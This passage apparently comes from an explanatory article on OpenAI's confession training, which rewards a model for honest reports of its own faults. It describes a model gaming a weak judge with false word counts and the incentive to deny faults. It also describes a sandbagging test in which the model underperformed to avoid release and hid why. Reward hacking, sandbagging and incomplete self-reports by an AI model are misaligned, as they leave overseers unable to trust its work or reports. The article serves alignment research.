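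It is harder to tell whether the model became more honest or just more thorough. Wu acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from greater effort, but argues that trying harder to report correctly is close to honesty for most purposes. He also points out that the test situations differed from the training data, so the model is less likely to have simply learned the training judge's preferences.

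### Is honesty the easiest route?

The report's judge makes mistakes too, so the model could learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues think honesty will usually be easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, it gets more reward on average by cheating. But an honest report doesn't require solving the problem. The model can point to the line of code that fooled the tests, and checking one stated fault is easier than searching a whole program for unknown ones.

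Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more when

v > d

Honesty is the better choice as long as the judge accepts honest admissions at a higher rate than false denials. Even a judge that accepts half of all false denials meets this condition if it accepts more than half of honest admissions.

OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the reports. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, which the judge was bad at checking. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model put the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted this. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rules, but the reports improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all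 its failures.

This is good evidence for the claim because the same weak judge scored both outputs, and the model learned to exploit it only in its answers. But a wrong word count is easy to confirm once someone points it out, which makes v high. Some faults are hard both to find and to explain. If a judge would accept 99% of false denials about a subtle fault, but only 95% of honest admissions because the explanation is complicated, the model gets more reward on average for denying the fault.

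A report can also be accurate about small faults and leave out a serious one. OpenAI scores reports for completeness, but a judge can't deduct points for an omission it doesn't know about. To make honesty about subtle faults the best choice, a developer would need a better judge or training examples with known faults.

Barak and colleagues found one apparent failure of this kind. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the model learned that it would not be released if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it was less likely to link its low score to a failure to meet its goals. In most of these borderline cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit. It is much easier for a judge to check whether an answer is wrong than to check why the model gave it.

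### Reports compared with written reasoning

Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Some don't use judgements of that reasoning in the reward, because training against a judge can make bad behaviour harder to detect, as Farquhar and colleagues warn about monitors in general. Confession training, by contrast, directly rewards the model's report for honesty. The report still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, which could be useful if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

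However, because the report has a fixed structure, it may cover every question the developer asks but miss a problem nobody thought to ask about, which written reasoning might reveal. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the reports, the reasoning or both. The reports helped in some tests, but in many others a monitor using them did worse than one using the reasoning. Those tests often involved detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which the reports are not designed to cover.

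Because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, OpenAI could add confession training to all of its reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises, though its experiments so far have been small. The method doesn't change the incentives for the answer. In the weak-judge experiment, the reports improved while the answers became worse by a stronger judge's standards. Trying to correct this by penalising admitted faults during training would again give the model a reason to deny them.
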